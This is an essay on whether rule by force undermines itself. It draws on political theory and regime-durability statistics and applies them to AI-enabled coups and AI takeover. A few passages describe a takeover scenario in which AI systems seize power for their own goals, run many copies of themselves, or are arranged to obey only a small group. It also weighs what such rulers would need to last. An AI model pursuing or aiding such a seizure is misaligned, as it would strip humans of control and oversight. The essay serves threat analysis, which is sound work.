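# Is power seized by force self-undermining, and what follows for AI takeover scenarios

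## The claim that force cannot sustain power

Since at least the sixteenth century, political writers have argued that power taken and kept by force destroys its own basis. A ruler, whether one person or a small group, depends on other people to grow food, collect taxes, stand guard and fight enemies, and any of them may stop. A ruler who relies on force gives them reasons to stop, and once they begin to, has little besides force to keep them obedient.

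People now also apply this old argument to advanced AI. It suggests that if a few people used AI to seize a country, or if AI systems seized it for themselves, the seizure might not last. But the argument assumes that rulers need people, and AI could do much of the work for which rulers have needed them. Whether the argument still applies depends on which version is meant, because writers have used it to make several different claims.

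Coercion here means getting people to obey by force or the threat of it. Legitimacy is the belief, among subjects or officials, that a ruler has a right to their obedience. It depends on what people believe, not on how decent the ruler is. A regime is the ruling group together with its rules for picking leaders. It can outlast any one leader, as the Soviet regime outlasted Lenin and Stalin.

### Why force might not be enough

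Étienne de La Boétie made the boldest statement of the claim in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote around 1548 as a French law student of about eighteen. He asked how a million people come to serve one man, often a weak and cowardly one. He answered that the tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and his subjects lend him the others he rules with. They therefore don't need to attack him, only to stop serving him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, and he compared the deserted tyrant to a colossus that breaks under its own weight when its pedestal is removed.

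The less famous half of the essay explains why this so seldom happens. The first generation submits because it must, but its children have known nothing else and obey without regret. Those who still want freedom may be numerous, but they do not know one another, because the tyrant has taken away their freedom to speak and act. Many other people profit from the tyranny. Five or six favourites have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under the six hundred, until almost as many people gain from tyranny as would prefer liberty. Amusements also keep people obedient. After Cyrus of Persia opened brothels, taverns and public games in the rebellious city of Sardis, he never again had to use force there. The *Discourse* as a whole explains the survival of tyranny at least as well as its fall. La Boétie was also asking only why people obey rulers they could easily overpower,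 and he exempted nations that a stronger enemy had beaten in war.

Two centuries later, David Hume began from the same observation, that the governed outnumber their governors. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that force is therefore always on the side of the governed, and that their governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". He applied this even to military despotism. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamelukes, the slave soldiers who enforced his rule, by their opinions.

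Hume used "opinion" to cover both the belief that a government has a right to rule and the belief that it serves people about as well as any other they could easily get. He treated fear as secondary, because one man can physically overpower only a few others. People who fear a tyrant are afraid of those who would carry out his orders, so their fear depends on a guess about what those others think. Even a wrong guess can keep people obedient. In a separate essay, *Of the Original Contract*, Hume added that even fleets and armies get their force from established authority. He was explaining what all rule consists of, and he expected opinion to support despots as well as republics, so his argument does not predict that despots will fall.

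Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the strongest man is never strong enough to stay master for good unless he turns his strength into a right to rule and his subjects' obedience into a duty. If force created that right, the right would last only as long as the force and then pass to whoever was stronger. A person who hands his purse to an armed robber does so out of prudence, and has no duty to hand it over if he can keep it. This argument shows only that force creates no duty, and leaves open how long force can sustain power. Elsewhere in the book, Rousseau predicted that a man who enslaved half the world would rule a crowd of slaves rather than a people, and that his empire would fall apart when he died. But he also conceded that slaves lose everything in their chains, even the wish to escape.

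The best-known modern version of this claim is in Hannah Arendt's *On Violence* (1969), which defines power as the human ability to act in concert. Power in this sense belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together. Arendt treats violence as the opposite of power because it relies on implements, and one person with enough of them can use it against everyone. She concludes that violence can destroy power but cannot create it. Her evidence is the history of revolutions. Governments have always had far better weapons than crowds, so further improvements hardly change the odds, which depend on whether soldiers obey. When soldiers stop obeying, the weapons change hands, as happened within a few hours in the Hungarian revolution of 1956.

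Part of this claim is true by definition, because force cannot produce power if power means willing cooperation. But that definition doesn't tell us how long a ruler who relies on force will last. Arendt more or less granted this. She wrote that a gun yields "the most instant and perfect obedience", and that a campaign like Gandhi's would have ended in massacre and submission had he faced Stalin or Hitler. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the essay that grew into the book, she also noted that utterly impotent regimes have survived for long periods because nobody tested them.

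### Hobbes and Machiavelli on conquest

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that a conqueror has the same rights as a sovereign chosen by agreement. People who choose a ruler do so from fear of one another, he reasoned, and people who submit to a conqueror do so from fear of him. If fear voided the agreement, no subject anywhere would owe obedience. The conqueror gains his rights when the defeated promise to obey in return for their lives and bodily liberty, not when he wins the battle. A captive in chains has made no such promise and may justly kill his master and leave.

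Hobbes and Rousseau therefore agree that force alone does not count as rule. They disagree about how hard it is to turn force into rule, and Hobbes thinks a promise made under threat is enough. Whether people keep such promises once the threat is gone is a factual question, and his evidence on it is weak. He observed that subjects in long-lived commonwealths never disputed the sovereign's power, which is nearly circular.

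More than a century earlier, Niccolò Machiavelli had made a better argument in *The Prince*, based on cases. He thought that how long a conquest lasted depended mostly on the kind of state conquered. A kingdom like that of the Turks, where every official was the ruler's servant, was hard to take but easy to hold, because nobody else had a following once the ruling family was gone. A kingdom like France was easier to take but harder to hold, because some discontented baron would always let an invader in, and the barons would still be there afterwards to help the next one. Free cities were the hardest to hold because their citizens never forgot their old liberty. Pisa, for example, rebelled against Florence after many years of subjection. Machiavelli thought the surest course was to destroy such a city or to live in it.

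Machiavelli also held that opinion depends on force, the reverse of Hume's view. He argued that persuading people is easy but keeping them persuaded is hard, so a founder needs the means to compel them when they stop believing. Savonarola, the friar who dominated Florence in the 1490s, had no such means and fell when the crowd lost faith in him. Machiavelli advised a conqueror to commit all his cruelties at once, because a ruler who spreads them out must always stand "with knife in hand" and can never depend on his subjects. His example in *The Prince* is Agathocles, a usurper in ancient Syracuse who committed his cruelties all at once and stayed in power.

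One of Machiavelli's observations implies that a failed uprising can leave coercive rule stronger than before, contrary to the idea that coercion undermines itself. Louis XII of France took Milan easily and lost it immediately, but Machiavelli noted that a ruler who retakes a rebel province is harder to dislodge the second time, because the revolt has given him grounds to punish offenders, investigate suspects and strengthen his weak points.

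Neither man thought that an army was sufficient. Machiavelli said that even the strongest army needs the favour of the inhabitants to take possession of a province. But both thought that the other things a ruler needs, such as a promise made out of fear, the extinction of the old royal family or some well-placed settlers, were easier to get than La Boétie's admirers tend to assume.

### Three versions of the claim

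The Arendt scholar Stonebridge writes in the introduction to a new edition of *On Violence* that violence can never produce "genuine or lasting political power". Genuine and lasting are different properties, and much of the trouble with the old claim comes from confusing them. The claim has at least three versions.

The strong version of the claim is that coercive rule must collapse. Every government ends eventually, so the claim is only testable if it sets a deadline. A single tyranny that outlasts the deadline would then refute it, and slavery alone provides candidates. A defender can reply that such rulers never relied on force alone. Arendt argued this about slaveholders, whose slaves outnumbered them, saying that they ruled through their organised solidarity with one another. She may well be right, but if a regime's survival is taken as proof that it rested on more than force, no regime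 could ever count against the claim. The claim would also have no bearing on a future ruler who really could do without supporters.

The statistical version of the claim is that coercive rule breaks down at a higher rate than rule by consent. This rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance that a regime or leader loses power in a given year. Differences in the rate compound quickly. For example, a hypothetical regime with a constant rate of 10 percent has about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 0.5 percent chance of lasting fifty. At a constant 2 percent, those chances rise to about 82 percent for ten years and 36 percent for fifty. A single durable tyrant does not refute this version. Testing it requires counts of many regimes, which political scientists have now made.

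Lock-in means that nobody can remove the holders of power for centuries or longer. By the same arithmetic, it would be hard to achieve. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need to keep its breakdown rate at about 0.07 percent a year throughout.

On the cost version, coercive rule may last indefinitely but is worth less to its holder than power held by consent. The relevant measure is the compliance cost, which is what a ruler must spend on watching, punishing and rewarding people to get a given amount of obedience. Machiavelli warned that an occupying garrison can consume all the revenue of the province it guards, and that it makes enemies of everyone who has to put up with the soldiers. Hume described a sultan who was master of any individual's life and fortune but could not impose a new tax. Arendt's warning that violence reduces the victor's own power is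 also about cost, though it is easy to read as a forecast of his fall.

These versions have very different implications for someone worried about a takeover. If the strong version holds, people can outlast the new ruler. If only the statistical version holds, they have decent odds of outlasting him, but no guarantee about what he does in the meantime. The cost version alone gives them no reason to expect his rule to end. It might deter a usurper who wants wealth, but not one who wants control however much he must spend. The versions also interact, because a ruler who spends his revenue on compliance has less left to pay his soldiers, and regimes with unpaid soldiers break down more often.

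### Leaders, regimes and coercive rule

A tyrant can also lose power without the tyranny ending. According to La Boétie, more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than escaped danger with their guards' help. One of his examples is the emperor Antoninus (Caracalla), whose killer, Macrinus, then took the throne himself. La Boétie had no sympathy for such conspirators, who wanted to drive out the tyrant but keep the tyranny.

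A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting ruler, and it can also bring down the regime. If one junta overthrows another and installs its own people and its own way of choosing leaders, the old regime has ended, but the population is still ruled by force. Coercive rule ends only when the successors govern mainly by consent.

An empire can break up without its subjects going free. Alexander the Great died young, and his generals fought over his empire and divided it, which fits Rousseau's image of the burnt oak fairly well. But as Machiavelli pointed out, Alexander's successors kept possession of Asia and had no difficulties except those their own ambitions caused.

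Evidence that dictators often fall is weak evidence that dictatorship is fragile, because a country could go through ten juntas in fifty years, a high rate of breakdown, without any break in coercive rule. Lock-in is ambiguous in the same way, since a regime could stay entrenched for centuries while its leaders came and went. Someone planning a coup will care about his own survival in office, but his subjects have more reason to care how long coercion lasts, whoever is in charge.

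### Two kinds of takeover and what they depend on

In an AI-enabled coup, a small human group seizes power by relying on AI for work that used to need many people. The most likely plotters already hold some office, such as a head of state, a general or the chief executive of a company that builds leading AI systems. They might use AI to plan the seizure, break into military networks or direct armed drones, or they might have arranged beforehand for the government's AI systems to obey only them. Arendt partly anticipated this in 1969, when she thought that only robot soldiers, which might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased, could overturn her argument. The new rulers would still be human, so they would age, quarrel and need to trust one another. At first, they would probably also need many people to keep the ports and power stations running.

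In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power to pursue their own goals. No human group directs them, although they might work through human allies for a time. This is much further from what the classic writers had in mind. La Boétie and Hume each describe a tyrant who needs helpers because he is only one person. AI systems can run as many copies of themselves as the available computers allow, so they might not be outnumbered as every human tyrant has been. It is uncertain whether the copies would stay loyal to one another. They would also depend on chips and electricity, and at first on the people who supply both.

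The old claim that force cannot sustain power rests on six things that coercive rulers have needed. Losing just one can bring a ruler down, so even if AI gave a usurper perfectly loyal soldiers, the usurper could still fall for lack of one of the others.

- Obedient subjects, who farm, work and pay taxes. La Boétie's whole remedy was for them to stop.
- No coordinated revolt. Discontent does a ruler little harm while the discontented cannot find one another.
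- Loyal enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police and officials who carry out the coercion. These are Hume's mamelukes, and his sultan could not simply drive them as he drove everyone else.
- Accurate information. Machiavelli advised the conqueror of a foreign province to go and live there, because a distant ruler hears of disorders only when it is too late to remedy them.
- Orderly succession, which Alexander failed to arrange.
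- Tolerable foreign rivals. Powerful outsiders tend to arrive at the invitation of the discontented, and France lost Milan for the second time, in Machiavelli's account, only when "all the world was against her".

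## How long seized power has lasted

Political scientists have measured how long several hundred autocratic regimes and leaders stayed in power, and the results give mixed support to the claim that seized power tends not to last. Leaders who take office by coup tend to lose it fairly quickly, and juntas are shorter-lived than other governments. Yet some of the bloodiest seizures of the twentieth century founded regimes that outlasted nearly all others. Most of the studies compare different kinds of autocracy and leave out democracies, so they are better at showing which coercive rulers last than whether coercion itself shortens a ruler's time in power.

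### Coups and juntas

The usual evidence that seized power is unstable is the coup trap, the tendency of one coup to lead to another. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, looked for it in 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Poor countries have more coups, so a country might have several simply because it stays poor, or because each coup damages the economy and makes the next more likely. Londregan and Poole allowed for influence in both directions. They found that poverty raised the risk of a coup considerably, while coups had little effect on growth. Even allowing for these effects, a past coup made further coups more likely.

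*Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) reports that military regimes survive for less time than either democracies or other kinds of autocracy. Officers who seize a government keep control of the guns and of a disciplined organisation trained to use them, so this finding counts against the view that weapons are enough to hold power. It is about the closest the literature comes to a direct comparison between rule by force and rule by consent, and it supports the old claim that power seized by force undermines itself.

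In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz followed 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010 and recorded when each one ended, whether or not democracy followed. About 13 percent of military regimes broke down each year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies. Leaders lost power more often than their regimes did, at 16 to 20 percent a year in military regimes and about 5 percent in monarchies.

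In these figures, "military regime" covers only governments in which a group of officers can restrain the leader. If a single officer has escaped those restraints, Geddes and her co-authors class his government as personalist, as they do civilian dictatorships in which one man controls policy and appointments.

The distinction matters because juntas often leave power by choice. Other officers carry out most removals of individual military leaders, but when a junta as a whole faces an economic crisis or mass protest, it often negotiates its exit from government. Officers worry that governing will split the army, and they have military careers to go back to. Such regimes tend to end peacefully and to be followed by democracy, so some of that 13 percent reflects rulers who had a tolerable alternative to ruling.

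Members of a junta can return to the barracks when they give up power, but a personal dictator usually has no such alternative. In the *New Data Set* figures, 69 percent of personalist leaders went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed after losing power. Military strongmen resist giving up power, and are more often removed by insurgency, uprising or invasion than juntas are. A small group that had seized a country with AI would also have no barracks to return to, so the high breakdown rate of juntas is probably a poor guide to how readily it would give up power.

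Juntas can also improve their chances of lasting by organising civilian support through a party. About 60 percent of dictators who seized power by armed force later created a party or allied themselves with an existing one. According to Geddes and colleagues, regimes whose military leaders created a party lasted three times as long on average as those without one. The party may not explain the whole difference, since a leader secure enough to build one may have been likely to last anyway. The figure still fits Hume's view that even soldiers depend on somebody's good opinion.

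Leaders who illegally stayed in office after their terms ended have kept power longer than leaders who took it by coup. They lasted an average of about 10.8 years past the date they should have left, while coup leaders averaged about 5.4 years in power. With income, population and several other differences held constant, coup leaders were about 2.4 times as likely to be ousted at any given moment.

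Neither group ruled by consent, so coercion can't explain the gap. The overstayers already controlled a working government and had shown they could survive a full term. A head of state who used AI to cancel an election would start with both advantages, but a general or company executive who used it to storm the capital would have neither.

Coercive rule is less fragile than these leaders' tenures suggest. In Geddes and colleagues' data, the average autocrat lasted about seven years before his removal, but the average regime lasted twice as long. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes brought the regime down, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. In Iran, for example, rule by clerics replaced the Shah's monarchy in 1979 without a democratic interval. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

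### When overthrowing a regime protects the new ruler

The coup trap covers very different events. A general who replaces the head of his own junta and a general who abolishes a monarchy have both carried out coups. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell (2018) separated the two. They collected data on 773 non-democratic leaders who took power between 1950 and 2016, and sorted them by how they entered and left office.

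Sudduth and Bell focused mainly on 139 leaders who had forcibly replaced a whole regime, 108 by coup, 27 by rebellion and 4 by popular protest. They compared these leaders with others who had risen irregularly inside a surviving regime, through a palace coup or an emergency appointment. For each year in office, they jointly estimated the chances of several outcomes, including staying on, resigning, dying naturally and being removed by different kinds of attack. They controlled for income, growth, war, the leader's age and the type of regime.

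Leaders who had overthrown a regime were three to five times less likely to be forced from power than those who had risen through a reshuffle. Sudduth and Bell's explanation is that a violent victory shows rivals that enough people will take risks for the leader. Rivals can't otherwise easily tell whether a dictator's followers are as devoted as he claims, because people in a dictatorship hide their opinions. An heir comes to power without having shown that kind of support. Isabel Perón was Juan Perón's wife, vice president and obvious successor in Argentina, but the army deposed her in less than two years.

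The protection has limits that narrow the finding considerably. It covers only attacks that must defeat the ruler's supporters directly, meaning rebellions, mass protests and coups against the whole regime. It doesn't reliably stop assassins, foreign armies or plotters in the ruler's own circle. For example, a child soldier killed Laurent Kabila of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, even though Kabila's following was strong enough for his son to take over. The protection also fades, and is no longer statistically detectable after eight or nine years in office.

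The third limit is that the new rulers don't stay in office noticeably longer than autocrats who came in by the regular procedure. About 60 percent of those who took power by coup, civil war or protest were still there three years later, much the same as for the regular entrants. Leaders who had entered regularly more often lost power to rival coalitions, while those who had overthrown a regime more often resigned. This is evidence against the idea that a violent beginning dooms a ruler, though it falls well short of showing that violence makes power secure.

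The coup trap mostly affects members of a ruling group who keep deposing one another. Sudduth and Bell found that leaders who came to power through a reshuffling coup, which replaces the leader but keeps the regime, ran a higher risk of being removed by another reshuffling coup. Leaders who came to power through a regime-changing coup were unusually unlikely to lose it to a second regime-changing coup.

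It is unclear whether a small group that won with AI would have the same protection. A rebel army's victory shows rivals that thousands of people will fight for its leader, while a victory won with software and drones would show that the group controls powerful machines. That might frighten rivals just as much, or they might conclude that anyone who takes control of the machines can rule.

### Why revolutionary regimes last

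The strongest evidence against the old claim comes from regimes founded in revolution. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of a 2022 book, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way define a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime by a mass movement outside the state, in which the old state collapses and the victors set about remaking society by force. They found twenty regimes that met this definition, after searching a list of 355 autocracies since 1900 and checking separately for governments too short-lived to be on it.

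By their estimate, 71 percent of revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies. The difference remained when they controlled for wealth, growth, oil and the type of autocracy. Even among regimes organised around a ruling party, which tend to last, those with revolutionary origins were less than half as likely to collapse in any given year.

In their explanation, revolutionary governments start out weak. They usually take over a country whose army and police have fallen apart, and some have hardly any organisation of their own. The Bolsheviks, for example, had almost no presence outside the major cities in October 1917. A cautious government in that position would look for allies, but revolutionaries seize land, attack churches, repudiate debts or try to spread the revolution abroad, often because they believe history or God is on their side.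 This provokes their enemies to fight, and seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to civil or foreign war.

A regime that survives such a war gains three advantages, one of which is a united elite. When everyone at the top expects to die if the regime falls, defection looks like treason, and even bitter rivals support each other. Trotsky despised Stalin and had the prestige to challenge him, but pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even after it had shut him out. In June 1941, the German army was advancing and Stalin bore much of the blame. When his colleagues came to his country house, he reportedly expected them to arrest him, but they did not.

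Loyal security forces also help revolutionary regimes last. Because the old army has dissolved, the revolutionaries build a new one, staff it with their own veterans and place party agents throughout it. Cuba's army grew from 5,000 soldiers to 300,000 under the threat of American invasion. The commanders regard the revolution as theirs, so they have less reason to defect than ordinary enforcers do. Stalin purged 90 percent of his top officers in 1937 and 1938 without provoking a coup. Of the twenty regimes, the military overthrew only those in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau.

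War also gives the regime an excuse and the means to destroy its rivals. The Bolsheviks used the civil war to wipe out the other socialist parties. The Chinese Communists broke up the gentry, clans, churches and secret societies that had kept earlier governments out of the villages. Discontented people can still protest afterwards, but they have no organisation to sustain a protest.

Levitsky and Way argue that moderation endangers revolutionary regimes in the long run. Revolutionaries in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau scaled back their programmes to avoid a fight, and so never acquired a united elite or a reliable army. Bolivia's regime fell after twelve years and Guinea-Bissau's after twenty-five. Radical regimes risk early military defeat. Foreign or foreign-backed forces destroyed the revolutionary governments of Hungary in 1919, Cambodia in 1979 and Afghanistan in 2001, and Finland's revolutionary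 government also soon fell to military defeat. Levitsky and Way acknowledge that they have too few cases to say with confidence when radicalism will prove fatal.

Arendt's reply about slaveholders applies here too, since the revolutionaries had mass movements behind them before they held any power. The 71 percent is therefore limited evidence about a small group that seizes power with AI. Levitsky and Way's definition of a revolutionary regime excludes military coups and programmes of radical change led by state officials, such as Nasser's in Egypt. A regime created by an AI-enabled coup would belong, by origin, with the less durable regimes. To last like a revolutionary regime, it would need another way to get a united leadership, obedient enforcers and a disorganised opposition.

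Nine of the twenty regimes were still in power when the book appeared: Algeria, Angola, China, Cuba, Eritrea, Iran, Mozambique, Rwanda and Vietnam. For most of them, the list is a guide only up to 2022, but two have since been through severe crises and were still in power in late 2026.

Israeli and American airstrikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba took the title a week later. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that by July nobody outside the leadership seemed to know where Mojtaba was. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026) reported that in November six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats dominated decision-making.

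Whether this is still the regime of 1979 depends on how a regime is defined. Geddes and colleagues code a regime as ended when a different group gains the power to choose leaders or set major policies. Revolutionary Guard commanders had long shared power with the clergy, and no rival movement has taken over, so the council looks more like a shift within the old elite than a new regime. That judgment is less clear-cut than it was a year earlier.

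Miguel Díaz-Canel was still Cuba's president and head of its Communist Party when he received a group of Colombian legislators in December 2026, according to Cubadebate's *Recibió Díaz-Canel delegación de congresistas colombianos* (2026). At the time, the same state news site carried a forecast that electricity supply would fall 1,680 megawatts short of demand at peak hours.

### From thirty years to a thousand

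The survival shares become easier to compare once they are turned into yearly breakdown rates. If a regime has the same chance *r* of falling every year, its chance of lasting thirty years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself thirty times. For the non-revolutionary autocracies:

(1 − *r*)³⁰ = 0.19, so *r* = 1 − 0.19^(1/30) ≈ 0.054

This is a breakdown rate of about 5.4 percent a year for the non-revolutionary regimes. The same calculation with 0.71 gives about 1.1 percent for the revolutionary regimes. The second rate is about a fifth of the first, which agrees with Levitsky and Way's estimate that revolutionary regimes broke down at barely a fifth of the rate of the others.

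The table compares these two rates with those for military regimes and monarchies, and with the rate that would give a regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

| Kind of regime | Breakdown rate per year | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 30 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military regimes, 1946–2010 | 13% | 5 years | 2% | under 0.001% |
| Non-revolutionary autocracies since 1900 | 5.4% | 13 years | 19% | 0.4% |
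| Monarchies, 1946–2010 | 2% | 34 years | 55% | 13% |
| Revolutionary regimes since 1900 | 1.1% | 61 years | 71% | 32% |
| Hypothetical thousand-year regime | 0.07% | 1,000 years | 98% | 93% |

Someone living under a new revolutionary regime probably would not have outlived it. But if its breakdown rate stayed constant, the regime would have about a one in 90,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance, the rate would have to be about one-sixteenth of the lowest rate for any group in the table.

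Assuming that regimes fall at a constant rate is a simplification, and the real rate surely varies. If regimes became steadily safer with age, the calculation would understate the oldest regimes' chances of survival. The list of twenty allows a rough check. Eleven of the regimes had passed their thirtieth year by 2022. Together they had ruled for about 320 years after their first thirty, and four had fallen, in Albania, Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and Mexico. That is a rate of about 1.2 percent a year, almost the same as for the first thirty years.

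Levitsky and Way give reasons to expect that these regimes don't become much more durable with age. The founders die, the sense of siege fades, and people stay loyal for careers and money rather than out of conviction. The willingness to fire on crowds seems to disappear with the founding generation. Soviet leaders used large-scale violence against protests much less from the mid-1960s, and in the late 1980s they had trouble getting the armed forces to crack down. The police apparatus and the weakness of organised opposition last longer.

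Every regime in these counts had ageing human leaders and human enforcers. The figures are a fair starting point for estimating how long a usurper who still depends on such people would last. They are much weaker evidence about a usurper who no longer depends on them, and any estimate for that case has to be based on what causes regimes to break down.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Twenty regimes is a very small sample, and the 71 percent slightly overstates their survival. Seven of the twenty fell within thirty years, so at most 65 percent can have lasted that long. The 71 percent seems to leave out the revolutionary governments of Finland and Hungary, which fell within months. The main data set includes only governments that survived to the end of a calendar year, and neither did. Including them raises the yearly rate of collapse from about 1.1 to 1.4 percent. The same rule excludes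 short-lived governments of other kinds, so it inflates both survival figures more than it distorts the comparison between them.

Chance matters more than these two omissions. With only eighteen regimes and five early breakdowns, the usual 95 percent margin of error around the 71 percent survival rate runs from roughly 45 to 85 percent, which corresponds to breakdown rates of about 2.6 and 0.5 percent a year. Even 45 percent is more than twice the 19 percent for other autocracies, so the evidence that revolutionary regimes last longer still holds. But even a breakdown rate of 0.5 percent a year is about seven times too high for a thousand-year regime.

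War may also have weeded out weak regimes without strengthening the survivors. This probably explains part of the pattern, but it can't easily explain all of it, because the 65 percent counts the regimes that died as well as those that survived. Some older feature of these countries could also have produced both the revolution and the durable regime. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions happen where states are collapsing or have lost a war, which should make the next regime weaker.

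Poverty is a more serious problem for the evidence on the other side. It makes coups more likely and might shorten the rule of whoever takes power, so governments founded by coup could be short-lived partly because they govern poor countries. Londregan and Poole adjusted for poverty when they estimated the coup trap, but the 13 percent breakdown rate for military regimes is not adjusted for it. Anyone who seized power in one of the countries that build leading AI systems would be taking over a rich state, and there have been few successful coups in rich states.

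Foreign pressure has also changed what happens after a coup. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, while most of those afterwards led to competitive elections. They attribute the change to Western governments, because the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold elections after their coups. A junta that leaves under this pressure counts as a breakdown, although its own subjects may have had little to do with its departure. The pressure can't explain the coup trap, since Londregan and Poole's data end in 1982. But some of the more recent fragility of military rule came from donors' threats to cut aid, and a usurper in Washington or Beijing wouldn't depend on such donors.

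## Whether legitimacy matters apart from fear and reward

The revolutionary regimes that lasted longest had sincere believers, but they also had secret police and plenty of jobs to hand out, so we can't tell from their survival alone which of these kept them in power. Lacking legitimacy weakens a usurper only if people's belief in their rulers' right to rule helps keep those rulers in power. If it does, the usurper has to make up for the missing belief with force or money.

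### Weber on why people obey

Most modern work on legitimacy starts from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* appeared posthumously in 1922. Weber thought that people obey out of habit, self-interest or affection, but that these motives alone are an unreliable basis for rule, so every ruler also tries to cultivate a belief in his right to command. His subjects may believe this because the arrangement is ancient, because they think he has extraordinary gifts, or because he holds office under rules they accept.

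Weber's claim about legitimacy is weaker than people often suppose. He allowed that subjects may fake loyalty, or submit because they are weak and see no acceptable alternative. He even thought that a ruler and his staff could drop the pretence of a right to rule if they shared interests closely enough and their subjects were helpless enough. The ruler would still need some basis for his relations with the staff. Weber's theory therefore allows for a regime that nobody outside the government considers legitimate.

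A person can also believe that a ruler is legitimate and still fear him. *Aztec Legitimacy* (Farley, 2013) quotes a passage that the political theorist Xavier Marquez found in a history of the Aztecs. When the Aztecs chose a new ruler, they made speeches urging him to behave well, because he was already "our lord, our executioner and our enemy". They accepted his right to rule and feared him, and it would be hard to tell how much of their obedience came from each.

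### Three supports for an autocracy

Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, built Weber's idea into a general model of autocracy. An autocrat can lose power to ordinary citizens, to organised opponents or to members of his own elite. In the model, legitimation deals mainly with the citizens, repression with the opponents, and co-optation with the elite. Co-optation means buying the support of possible rivals with money, posts or influence.

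Legitimacy, repression and co-optation can each partly substitute for the others. Citizens who accept a regime produce fewer opponents for it to repress. Rivals are easier to buy off when the regime is popular, and a rival who has been bought off won't lead a protest. Burma's generals relied heavily on co-optation after they lost an election. They collected incriminating evidence on their own officers and gave each one a domain profitable enough to keep him loyal without making him too powerful. The generals stayed in power for another two decades.

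The substitution has limits, partly because repression has unpredictable effects. Researchers have found that it reduces dissent, increases it or makes no difference. A regime that justifies itself by prosperity and order also has trouble explaining mass arrests, while a regime with a strong ideology can present the victims as enemies. Gerschewski therefore expected stable autocracies to fall into two groups, one combining ideology with heavy repression and a ruling party, and the other combining economic performance with milder repression and informal patronage. In *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, he adds that few autocrats can do everything at once, and he tests the two combinations on 45 East Asian autocracies.

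The model does not settle whether belief has an effect of its own. Gerschewski acknowledges assuming that some idea of legitimacy lies behind every political order, and in 2013 he had only illustrative cases to support it. He also counts satisfaction with economic growth and public safety as legitimation, calling it "specific support". But a citizen who tolerates a dictator because her wages are rising is responding to a reward and need not think he has any right to rule. Weber's kind of legitimacy is closer to what Gerschewski calls "diffuse support", an attachment to what the regime is or represents, which he admits is much harder to measure. Lueders and Croissant tested the model in 2014 on autocracies that hold competitive elections, and it had only limited success in explaining which survived.

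### Evidence that belief reduces the need for force

A proper test has to compare people who face the same punishments and rewards but differ in whether they see the authority as legitimate. The psychologist Tom Tyler attempted this in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke laws against speeding, littering, shoplifting and other everyday offences. He also asked how likely they thought they were to be caught, and whether they felt they ought to obey the police and courts. People who felt that obligation reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. The effect was modest, and people's own sense of right and wrong mattered more.

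Tyler relied on people's own reports of minor offences in a democracy, and people who break the law may come to respect it less in order to justify what they did. In 2017, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research that followed Tyler's and concluded that it had not established that legitimacy causes compliance.

Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman came closer to showing cause and effect in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Their subjects played a game in which each could cooperate or cheat, and voted on whether to fine cheats. A computer sometimes ignored the votes and decided at random, so some groups got the fine by voting for it while others had the same fine imposed on them. The fine increased cooperation more when it came from a vote, even among players who had voted the same way. Since the penalty was identical, something besides fear and reward caused the difference.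 It may have been respect for the vote, but the result of a vote also gives players a hint about what the others will do.

Evidence about whole countries is weaker, because it mostly records what rulers say about themselves. Steffen Kailitz classified the regimes that have existed since 1946 by how they justify their rule, and he and Daniel Stockemer found that communist regimes and hereditary monarchies were the most durable autocracies. Both kinds justify their rule elaborately. But communist regimes also have party cells in factories and political officers in the army, and royal families have a settled way of choosing the next ruler. The comparison therefore can't show whether these regimes lasted because of their justifications or their organisation.

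Julia Grauvogel and Christian von Soest's *Claims to Legitimacy Count* (2014) compared 120 episodes of international sanctions between 1990 and 2011. Sanctions tended to strengthen autocrats who made strong claims to legitimacy and had few economic and social ties to the countries imposing them, because such rulers could present the sanctions as an attack on the nation. The method identifies combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, but doesn't estimate the size of any effect. Grauvogel and von Soest later asked experts on 98 countries how each government justified its rule between 1991 and 2010. This survey improved the data on rulers' claims but didn't measure whether anyone believed them.

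Together, these studies make it likely that a sense of obligation affects obedience. None of them measures how much more force a ruler would need if people felt no obligation.

### The case against legitimacy

The political scientist Adam Przeworski, who had lived in Communist Poland, argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that an organised alternative endangers an authoritarian regime, while a loss of legitimacy by itself poses little danger. His reasoning, which goes back to a paper he wrote around 1980, concerns the choices of people inside the regime.

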